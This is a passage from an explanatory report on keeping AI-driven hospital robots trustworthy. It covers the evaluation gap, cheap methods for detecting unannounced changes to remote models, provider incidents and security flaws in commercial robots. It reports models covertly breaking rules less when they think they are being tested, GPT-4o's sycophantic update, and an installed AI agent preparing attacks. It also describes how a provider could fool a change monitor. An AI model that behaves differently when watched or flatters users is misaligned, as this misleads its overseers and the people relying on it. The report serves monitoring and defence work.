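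In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) looked at how often OpenAI models secretly broke rules in staged situations. They found causal evidence that the models do so less when they believe they are being evaluated and more when they believe they are not. A clean test result can therefore overstate how well such a model will behave once deployed.

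The risk that a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test applies mainly to a robot's remote planning model. It hardly applies to the policy that moves the arm, since a policy that carries on as usual when its instruction reads "xxx" cannot tell that it is being tested. The planning model receives text and pictures, and details such as an unusually tidy corridor or a patient named "Test Patient 3" could reveal an acceptance test. None of the robot experiments above checked whether a planning model drove more carefully during a test, so this possibility is inferred from work on text and should not be treated as an observed fault in robots. A model could also mistake a real ward for a simulation and act as though nobody could get hurt.

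The practical remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary work. A hospital could replay requests and images from its own working days, mixed in with live ones, so that few clues distinguish the test from real use. Measuring performance during ordinary work goes further, because the conditions are then real.

### Would better tests close the evaluation gap?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that good results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The reasons it gives include that many tests cover a narrow set of tasks, some models were trained on the test questions, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In robotics, LIBERO is a clear example of the first two problems because its test tasks are copied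 from the training tasks.

There is a strong case that LIBERO was simply a bad test and that LIBERO-Plus is a better one. Richer testing exposed the policies' dependence on camera position, their memorised object locations and their failure to follow instructions, all before anyone put them to work. Giving a policy a blank instruction is an especially good test because it takes almost no effort and shows whether a policy that completes a task is actually following its instruction. Testers can probably catch any failure that they can name in advance and reproduce.

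The number of conditions grows fast, however, when features are combined. Even if each of seven features has only one altered setting, there are 120 combinations of two or more. Fei and colleagues caution that the features may depend on one another, so a policy that works with either dim light or a moved cup may still fail when the two occur together. Simulation makes it practical to test many variants. On a physical robot, at a hypothetical two minutes an attempt, running each of the 10,030 variants once would take 14 days without a break, and the hospital fleet would have its next firmware by then.

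Testers also have to choose the right features to vary. The policy that fell to 9.8% when the camera moved did well when the wording, lighting, background or noise changed. If the testers had not moved the camera, they would have had no warning of this weakness. The only way to check that a list of features is complete is to put the robot to work and see what goes wrong. And if developers start to train on the published variants, a high score will again show mainly that the policy was trained for the test.

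The test cannot catch other failures because their causes, such as an edit to the planning model's instructions, arise after it. Repeating the rich test after each change would catch many of these failures, provided the hospital learns of the change. Between tests, the hospital would need monitors that catch failures as they happen.

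## Repeated measurement of remote models: unannounced changes and how to detect them

The hospital can detect unannounced changes to its robots' remote model by sending it the same questions every week and comparing the answers. This method, called change detection, doesn't require access to the provider's servers, because the hospital only needs to send requests and read the replies.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

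Some of the best-known early evidence that remote models change came from ChatGPT, which in 2023 ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of both models on the same tasks, one of which was to say whether a number is prime. On 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

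The prompt included an instruction for the models to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 followed it, averaging 638 characters per answer, and the instruction raised its accuracy from 60% to 84%. In June, GPT-4 skipped the steps and answered in about four characters, nearly always that the number wasn't prime.

An earlier version of the study tested only prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that this measured a habit of guessing. They tried 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version almost none. They concluded that neither version could do the task, and that the model's behaviour had changed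 but not its capability.

This doesn't quite fit the later result, because a model that always answers "prime" would score only 50% on a balanced set. The difference is probably because Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, which made all of theirs hard, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range in which about two-thirds of the non-primes are even or end in 5. A model that recognised those and answered "prime" for everything else would score 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March.

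AI as Normal Technology points out that a product built on a remote model can break whether the model's capability or its behaviour has changed. The June version of GPT-4 also tended to put extra text around the code it wrote, so the output no longer ran as it stood, even if the code was correct. A robot whose software accepts only the name of a tool could fail in the same way if the model started adding a friendly sentence.

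OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate, dated products, so the study measured how much an update can change a model, but not whether providers alter a model while keeping its name. Detecting such unannounced changes requires constant measurement, which is expensive with ordinary test questions. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

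### Log-probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for detecting changes in a model, which costs 14 cents a year per model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities along with the answer. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and −0.69 means a probability of about 50%.

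These numbers are much more informative than the word itself. A model may answer "Hello" before and after an update, while the probability of "Hello" falls from 61% to 55%. But the numbers also vary when nothing has changed. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different chips. The method therefore has to separate a real shift from this background variation:

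1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. Do this N times in each of two periods.
2. For every token that appears in the replies, average its log probability over each period. If a token is missing from one reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens. This gives the statistic S.
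4. Pool the replies from both periods, split them at random into two groups of N, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as it was for the real periods.

In symbols, with k tokens whose averages are aᵢ in the first period and bᵢ in the second:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k

Suppose a model returns just two tokens, and we take four readings in each of two weeks. The figures are invented.

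| Token | Week 1 readings | Average | Week 2 readings | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "Hi" | −1.20, −1.22, −1.18, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.00, −1.02, −0.98, −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

S is the average of 0.10 and 0.20, which is 0.15. There are 70 ways to split eight replies into two groups of four. Only the real split and the same split with the weeks swapped give an S as large as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. By the usual standard of 0.05, the model has changed, although "Hello" is still its most likely reply.

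To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small, openly available models. They trained some copies further, on as little as one example, and in others they deleted some of the weights (the model's internal numbers) or added noise to them. The accuracy score in the table is the chance that a method rates an altered copy as more changed than an unaltered one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The costs assume one round of questions an hour at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

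| Method | Accuracy score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing longer answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the top two scores overlap, so the algebra questions may be as accurate overall as log-probability tracking, but they cost more than 2,000 times as much. Log-probability tracking is clearly better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,000, whereas one in 16 had to be deleted for the algebra questions to detect the change reliably, and half for the longer answers. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a light form of extra training that changes the weights much less than full training does.

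### Hourly measurements of 189 endpoints

An endpoint is a network address where a provider serves a particular model. Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers.

They compared each endpoint's latest 24 readings with the 24 before them, and flagged a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also greater than 1. An S of 1 means that a typical token in the list became about 2.7 times more or less likely. This rule is much stricter than a p-value below 0.05. An hourly test at that level would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. But the stricter rule would not have flagged the shift of 0.15 in the example above, so they probably missed many small changes.

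The changes are still only suspected because nobody outside the providers could check them. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers, but xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The model a customer uses can change even when the published file doesn't, because the provider decides which copy to run, on which chips, and whether to compress it to save money.

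The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If the hospital fleet's remote model changed at that rate, it would have a 58% chance of changing at least once in a year, on top of the 26 firmware updates. Providers differed widely. Fireworks averaged 2.2 changes a year, while OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of tracking. By the 3/n rule, finding no changes in that time is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.43 a year.

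### Detecting changes from the text alone

Many providers do not return log probabilities. Of the endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, only 23% returned them. A provider can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, but not for those sent to OpenAI directly.

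*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor called B3IT, which needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which the model's two best answers are almost exactly tied.

A model gives each possible token a score, and a setting called temperature determines how much chance enters into the choice between them. If A and B are the only serious candidates, and A's score is higher by d, the probability of A at temperature T is:

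P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When a model scores two possible answers, A and B, equally, each comes up half the time at any temperature. Suppose a tiny update raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, A's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting the change would take hundreds of thousands of replies. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update raises it to 99.995%. A prompt that used to produce a mixture of answers now almost always produces A, so a few replies are enough to detect the change.

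An ordinary prompt is useless for detecting such a small update. If A was already ahead by 2, the update increases its lead to 2.01, and at low temperature the model answers A every time both before and after. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for almost any small change to the model, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero if there is one best answer, but grows without limit if there is a tie.

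Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding makes them more common, and slight variation between requests also helps to produce mixed answers. To find prompts that behave this way, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to establish how often each answer normally appears. Every later check sends each of the five prompts three times.

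A monitor can send five prompts three times each, using prompts to which the model is equally likely to give either of two replies. Any one prompt will return three identical replies a quarter of the time by chance, so a single match is weak evidence of a change. If the prompts are independent, all five will each return three identical replies by chance only about once in 1,000 checks. After an update that makes one reply to each prompt much more likely than the other, this will happen nearly every time.

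In laboratory tests on altered copies of nine open models, B3IT reached an accuracy score of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also uses only text scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues then searched for suitable prompts on 131 commercial endpoints, serving 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. They had already monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection once a day for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. The provider Together AI had published the reason for one of these changes. From 29 January 2026, it redirected requests for a small Mistral model to another model with twice as many parameters. Similar redirections may explain two other changes, both involving a DeepSeek model.

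Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the earlier study. The two studies tracked different endpoints and used different rules for counting a change, so this is weak evidence that providers now change models more often.

Both methods look only at the start of a reply, so they could miss a change that appears only later, such as a setting that makes answers shorter. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, compare whole texts instead. They measure features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary across many replies, and test whether the distributions differ. This can reveal a shift in tone across thousands of answers even if no single answer looks odd. It also requires far more text. For each OpenAI model, they generated 2,000 fictional reviews, along with news stories and tweets.

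### Changes that providers have confirmed

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

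Before launch, the update generally did well on tests with prepared questions, and a small group of users who tried it first liked it. Their approval was weak evidence that the update was good, since people tend to like flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. It didn't announce the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

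A model can also get worse when nobody has tried to change it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs in the software that served its Claude models in August and September 2025. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a different purpose and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Another bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and a third could make the system drop the most probable token.

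Anthropic deployed a fix for the misrouting on 4 September, 30 days after it began. The company's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. User complaints led to the investigation, but at first they did not stand out from the usual mix of praise and criticism. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

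Outside monitoring might have missed the early weeks too. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a tester who sends one request an hour has only an 18% chance of hitting the fault in a day. The hospital fleet, at one request per delivery, would hit it about 160 times in the same day. The errors would also be unevenly spread, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. One robot could make repeated errors over a morning while the others worked normally.

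Some changes affect only the instructions given to a model. Three times in 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot on the social network X ran on altered instructions. Chauvin and colleagues cite statements in which xAI and one of its staff blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a faulty update for the third. Grok on X had its own instructions, so someone testing the same model through xAI's developer interface would probably have seen nothing unusual. A hospital that monitored only its robots' remote model would likewise miss a change to the robots' instructions about entering patients' rooms.

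Another Anthropic case shows the same gap. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the causes were three changes to the product, while the underlying model and the interface that developers use were unaffected. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of thinking, added an instruction to keep replies short, and introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the record of the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. The short-reply instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, the instruction lowered scores on one of them by 3%.

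The lost reasoning made Claude forgetful and repetitive, much like the simulated robot that repeated one movement when it had no record of its earlier actions.

### The Kumma bear

The clearest example in a physical product is Kumma, a chatbot teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, describes tests of Kumma and three other toys with built-in chatbots. Kumma gave details of how to find and light matches, and talked at length about sexual matters when the testers raised them. The report notes that companies sell such toys for children aged 3 to 12, but largely base them on the same technology as chatbots for adults.

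Kumma's default model at the time was GPT-4o. The report came out on 13 November 2025, and within days OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's rules, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). FoloToy announced a safety audit and a pause in sales, and its website then listed a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Kumma was back on sale before the end of the month. Futurism reported that the web page where customers choose the bear's model now offered two versions of GPT-5.1.

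In December, PIRG found that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The new model may be the reason, but FoloToy could also have changed the bear's instructions or filters during its audit, and these reports do not show which caused the difference.

Within about a month, the same stuffed bear went from failing PIRG's test to giving much safer answers on the same topics. The November result no longer described the product in the shops, so a safety label sewn into the bear would have been out of date. The December result will apply only until the next change of model, and it may not describe every bear sold that month, since families could choose different models.

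PIRG, an outside group that bought the toy, found the problem. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* describes a later PIRG report suggesting that leading AI companies do little to check how paying developers use their models. If so, a supplier's contract with a model provider gives a robot's owner little assurance.

### From an alarm to a decision about the robot

When one of these methods raises an alarm, the hospital knows that the answers have changed, but not whether the robots have become more dangerous. One of the 37 changes in the first field study was probably cosmetic, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. A security fix would set off the same alarm as a harmful update. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and a sensitive detector would probably have flagged all of them.

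So the sensible response to an alarm is to repeat the tests that matter. Chauvin and colleagues recommend running a cheap detector all the time and a full examination only when it finds a change. The hospital might put a few hundred recorded requests and images through the model again and check which tool it calls for each. If the new answers would send a robot into the wrong room, staff can go back to carrying samples by hand until the supplier fixes the problem.

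Taking readings more often is an easy way to shorten the delay before an alarm. At one reading an hour, collecting 24 readings from a changed model takes a day, during which the fleet attempts 20,000 deliveries. Taking one reading a minute would cut that to 24 minutes and still cost only about $8.40 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

The detector may raise no alarm even when something is wrong. A model that hasn't changed can still fail when a ward moves or a camera slips, and detecting that kind of drift requires data from the robots themselves. A dishonest provider could also recognise the letter "x" and send it to an old copy of the model while customers got the new one. Chauvin and colleagues consider this risky for the provider, because inconsistencies could show up elsewhere and being caught would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

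Access is the greatest practical obstacle, because the robot supplier, not the hospital, normally has the account with the model provider. The hospital could open its own account and test the same model by name. This would catch many changes to the model itself, but not an edit to the supplier's instructions or an unannounced switch to another provider.

To cover those as well, the test requests have to travel the same route as real ones. A supplier could give the hospital a test mode that accepts a stored image and a written request and returns the action the robot would have taken, while the robot stays still. The supplier could also run the detector itself and pass on every alarm, but the hospital would then depend on the company it was trying to check. A cooperative provider could instead offer attestation of the software on its servers.

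## Security examinations of robots on sale: what they send, accept and leave open

To find out where a robot sends its data and who else can give it commands, security researchers buy one, take it apart and try to break into it. Test questions to the remote model cannot reveal either. The researchers' results apply to the firmware they examined and to the supplier's servers as they were at the time.

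### How researchers examine a robot

The researcher usually starts with the firmware, copying the files from the robot's storage and working out what each program can do. This often reveals things the manufacturer never advertised. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, found that every Unitree G1 protected its settings files with the same secret key, so anyone who extracts it from one robot can use it on the others. But a program that can stream video may never do so, and the firmware doesn't include the software on the supplier's servers. Some of the robot's files may also stay unreadable. Mayoral-Vilches fully broke only one of the two layers of encryption on the G1's settings.

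Recording a robot's network traffic shows which addresses it contacts, when, and how much it sends. Encryption normally hides the contents, unless the researcher controls the robot and can copy the data before it is encrypted. A short recording can also miss infrequent uploads. If a robot uploads a map of the building once a day, a ten-minute recording has a 0.7% chance of catching the upload. Recording traffic at the robot doesn't show who reads the data after it arrives.

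Finally, researchers test the wireless and cloud interfaces by sending requests that a stranger could send and seeing which ones work. A successful takeover proves that the robot tested was vulnerable that day, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it was secure. As with a clean safety test, another researcher may find a problem by trying something different.

Researchers also can't lawfully break into other people's robots, so they test on very few. Two researchers checked a flaw in a Unitree robot dog on each other's machines, and the researcher who examined Shark vacuums bought two. Researchers can prove that a stranger could get into the robots they test, but they have to infer that the same is true of the rest of the fleet.

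### What the Unitree G1 sends

A G1 reported its status every 300 seconds in a ten-minute recording on 9 September 2025, which was long enough for two or three reports. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, each report was about 4.5 kilobytes and listed the battery's condition, the robot's orientation, the force and temperature at every joint, the processor load, and which programs were switched on. The robot connected to two outside servers, which the researchers describe as Chinese infrastructure, within five seconds of starting up, and reconnected within seconds if the link dropped. It did not ask the owner for consent, and the researchers found no setting to turn the reports off.

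The same brief gives continuous data rates of 1.03 megabits per second to one server and 0.39 to the other, far more than the status reports alone would produce. A 4.6-kilobyte report every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits per second, less than 1/8,000 of the higher rate. Over a ten-hour working day, the reports would total about half a megabyte and the two continuous streams more than 6 gigabytes.

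Both figures could be right if the recording, made at only one point in the software, missed most of what the robot was sending. The higher rate could also have been a short burst, or the measurement could have included data moving between the robot's own parts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues do not explain the difference. It matters because a megabit per second is enough to carry compressed video and 120 bits per second is not. A hospital could settle the question for its own robots, without breaking any encryption, by checking on its router how much data each one sends in a week.

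The evidence about cameras and microphones is weaker than the evidence about batteries.

| Data | What the researchers observed | Did it reach outside servers? |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, joints, orientation, running programs | Contents of the status reports | Yes |
| Sound | Microphones recording continuously, with no sign to the user | Not confirmed |
| Video | A working camera feed, and software for streaming to the cloud | Not confirmed |
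| Laser scans and position | Data passing between the robot's own programs | Not confirmed |
| Conversations | An open connection from the chat program to a third server | Contents not shown |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their limited inspection did not confirm surveillance through these channels. Yet the abstract of the longer report lists audio and visual data among the data the robot sends to external servers, while its conclusions mention only the kind of data in the table's first row. The researchers did establish that sound and images travel unencrypted over the robot's local network, so an intruder on that network could collect them without Unitree's help.

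The longer report's language goes well beyond this evidence. It calls humanoids "pre-positioned cyber weapons awaiting activation", based on an experiment in which the researchers themselves installed an AI agent on the G1. The agent mapped Unitree's servers and prepared attacks that the researchers did not carry out. The experiment is worrying because it shows what an intruder could do with a robot inside a company's network, but it does not show that Unitree had planned anything.

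The overall verdict was also milder than the headlines. Mayoral-Vilches gave the G1's security a grade B, and the brief calls it the most mature the team had seen in a commercial robot. The brief also credits the G1 with having no secret keys built into its software, which contradicts its own main finding. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which produced both documents and develops the kind of security AI they recommend as the remedy.

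The remaining problem is that the robot sends technical data to its manufacturer without telling the owner or providing a way to turn this off. The data itself is ordinary. A supplier needs joint temperatures to detect a failing joint before the robot falls on someone, and the hospital fleet's supplier would collect much the same data.

Unitree responded on 29 September 2025, nine days after two other researchers published a way to take over its robots. In a statement quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the company acknowledged "security vulnerabilities and network-related issues" and said it had completed most of the fixes. The quoted passage does not mention telemetry.

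### Unitree from 2025 to 2026

Researchers have examined Unitree's robots often enough to show how one manufacturer's products change over time. The main accounts of the four weaknesses below are Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, IEEE Spectrum, NIST's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026) and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.

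| Weakness | Robots | Made public | What a stranger could do | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access tunnel | Go1 robot dog | 2025 | Locate robots and watch their cameras over the internet | Unitree shut the service down by the time of Axios' report |
| UniPwn | Go2 and B2 robot dogs, G1 and H1 humanoids | 20 September 2025 | Take full control from Bluetooth range | Unitree promised updates "in the near future" on 29 September |
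| CVE-2026-1442 | All models on offer in February 2026 | February 2026 | Alter a firmware update so that a robot would still trust it | None listed |
| UniBLEed | G1 EDU, a version of the G1 | 27 August 2026 | Take full control from Bluetooth range | Cloud fix in July 2026, new firmware on 1 September |

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found the Go1 tunnel while tinkering with their own robots. A stranger could also drive the robot dog if its owner had not changed the default password. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed at some point. Makris told Axios that they couldn't say whether Unitree had built the way in deliberately or through carelessness. Unitree blamed hackers who had illegally obtained the key to an outside company's tunnel service, and said that newer models such as the Go2 and the humanoids were unaffected.

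The newer models had a different flaw. Makris and Finisterre wrote to Unitree about UniPwn in May 2025, stopped getting answers in July and went public in September. The four models in the table share common firmware, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), so one mistake affected them all. The researchers warned that an infected robot could take over others within Bluetooth range, which could then infect more. Makris added that an intruder could secretly stop a robot from installing new firmware. An update may therefore fail on robots that are already infected.

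The weakness in the update process, CVE-2026-1442, is less immediate but more of a problem for anyone who relies on firmware versions. Unitree encrypts its updates, but an attacker can obtain what is needed to decrypt them, and the robot may then accept an altered update as genuine. When NIST published the entry on 27 February 2026, nobody had publicly documented a way to install such an update without the owner noticing. Even so, an owner could not be sure that an update came from Unitree just because the robot accepted it.

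The Go2 robot dog shows how quickly a security examination becomes outdated. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, described one way to take over a Go2 running firmware 1.1.7 and another, through the same component, in version 1.1.11. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw, in versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, with no known attacks. A buyer who checked version 1.1.11 only for the first flaw and did not find it would have been wrong to call the robot secure.

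Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 and found UniBLEed. An intruder could listen and watch through the robot, alter the software that controls its movements, or disable collision detection on a machine weighing about 40 kilograms, according to a statement quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). A compromised G1 could also attack another, though Laflamme tried this with only two robots in one room.

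Unitree responded much better this time. It fixed the part of the problem on its servers within about two months of the report and paid Laflamme a reward, and Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal. The firmware took longer to fix, and on 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm that any version fixed the faults in the robot itself. Four days later, Unitree released version 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Laflamme has not checked whether it does.

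### Repairs made on the server

Part of the UniBLEed attack relied on Unitree's cloud. A key protected each robot's wireless setup, and the cloud service released that key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added the check in July 2026, and the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it stopped working on every G1 EDU, including robots whose owners had never installed an update.

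Changing the server closed the easiest way in, but the faults in the robot's firmware remained, and someone might still reach them by another route. A stranger who had collected a robot's key before July might also still have it.

A researcher who publishes as tokay0 found that the digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum could be used to command others through the company's cloud. Anyone who did this could also see live feeds from models with cameras, stored maps of people's homes, and their Wi-Fi passwords. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, reports that in 24 hours tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in a single cloud region, and about 674,000 devices responded to a probe. Those vacuums were visible on the network, but nobody has shown that an attacker took them over.

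The fault was in the permissions attached to the certificates, so the repair was entirely on the company's side of the cloud, according to Tom's Hardware. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, received the report on 1 March 2026 and had still not fixed the flaw when tokay0 published it on 13 July, according to CyberInsider (2026). The fix came on 20 July, 141 days after the report but only seven after publication. SharkNinja then said it had "completely addressed" the problem, according to Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026).

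A test of a Shark vacuum on 19 July would have found that strangers could access it. The same test on 21 July would have found that they could not, because the company had tightened the permissions on its servers without changing the firmware. The company could loosen those permissions again with a similar edit, perhaps by accident while adding a feature, and owners would see no new version number in either case. A security certificate for a cloud-connected robot therefore needs to state when the servers were tested as well as the firmware version, and somebody has to repeat the test.

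Firmware fixes reach robots one at a time. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers flaws that could let an attacker send malicious updates to home robots. It lists the affected versions separately for seven models or series. A T20 vacuum, for example, stays vulnerable until it runs version 1.25.0 or later. Updating firmware is slower than making a change in the cloud, but an owner can check the version to see whether the fix has arrived.

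A central server also makes a single mistake much more damaging. In February 2026, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer a new DJI robot vacuum with a game controller and gained access to thousands of other people's vacuums, according to Lichtenberg's *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (2026). In October, he could reach 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the entire active fleet of another company, Energize Lab, as TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports. If the hospital group's supplier made the same mistake, all 500 delivery robots would be exposed together.

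Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, has published three flaws in the controller app for the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. The agency's advisory lists no solution. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone connected to the robot's own Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. An attacker could also cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control.

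### How common are such flaws?

A public database that opened on 2 December 2026 collects known security flaws in robots and drones, and in the AI software that such machines use. Its compilers are the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to DEF CON, a conference for hackers. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the results of its first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
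|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws attackable over a network with no login or action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only eight of the records outside the 79.1% need an attacker to touch the robot. The rest of that fifth presumably require someone who can already run software on the machine. The 79.1% is also of limited use for judging robots in particular, since only 255 of the records are specific to them. The 65.5% is more informative for a hospital.

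The 49.8% includes only fixes that the group could confirm. The true share may be higher, because a company that corrects a permission on its server may leave no public trace. Still, the group found evidence of a fix for 90% of the flaws in AI software, and robot makers have no obvious reason to hide so many more of their repairs, so some of the gap is probably real.

The database counts published flaws, so these percentages don't measure how likely a given robot is to be insecure. It has no entries for robots that researchers examined without finding a flaw, or for robots that nobody examined. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A manufacturer whose robots cost ten times as much could have no published flaws simply because no independent researcher has bought one.

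Unitree's long list of flaws is therefore poor evidence that its robots are less secure than others, although American lawmakers have treated the Go1 tunnel as a matter of national security. The security company IOActive (2026) reports that it found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in 2017 when it examined more than a dozen robots from several other manufacturers, including SoftBank and Universal Robots.

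The totals also depend on what the compilers count. Mayoral-Vilches writes that researchers had classified more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in robotic systems by 2020, about four times the number of robot records in the new database. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019), which presented an earlier catalogue, criticized the general databases of the time for holding too little information about robots and for bias in what they did hold.

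Commercial interests may affect the selection too. VicOne, a security firm that sells protection for robots, helped to build the new database, and the organisers of the community's event, Robotic Hacking Village, describe themselves as the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory. VicOne calls the programme vendor-neutral. These ties are no reason to doubt individual records, which other people can check, but the judgement that 81 flaws could seriously affect physical safety deserves more caution.

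Almost everything in these examinations is a demonstrated weakness rather than a known attack. There is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw, for example. That is somewhat reassuring, but owners can report an intrusion only if the robot has a way to reveal it. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 had no attestation of its running programs, so an owner whose robot still walked and talked normally might never learn that somebody had altered it.

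## Trials of monitoring methods: watching one robot and watching a fleet

An owner who can't tell whether somebody has altered a robot can still watch what the robot does. A runtime monitor is a program that checks one task at a time as the robot works, and warns somebody or stops the robot when failure looks likely. Fleet statistics combine the results of thousands of tasks, and can reveal a small rise in failures that nobody would notice on a single robot.

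### How Sentinel works

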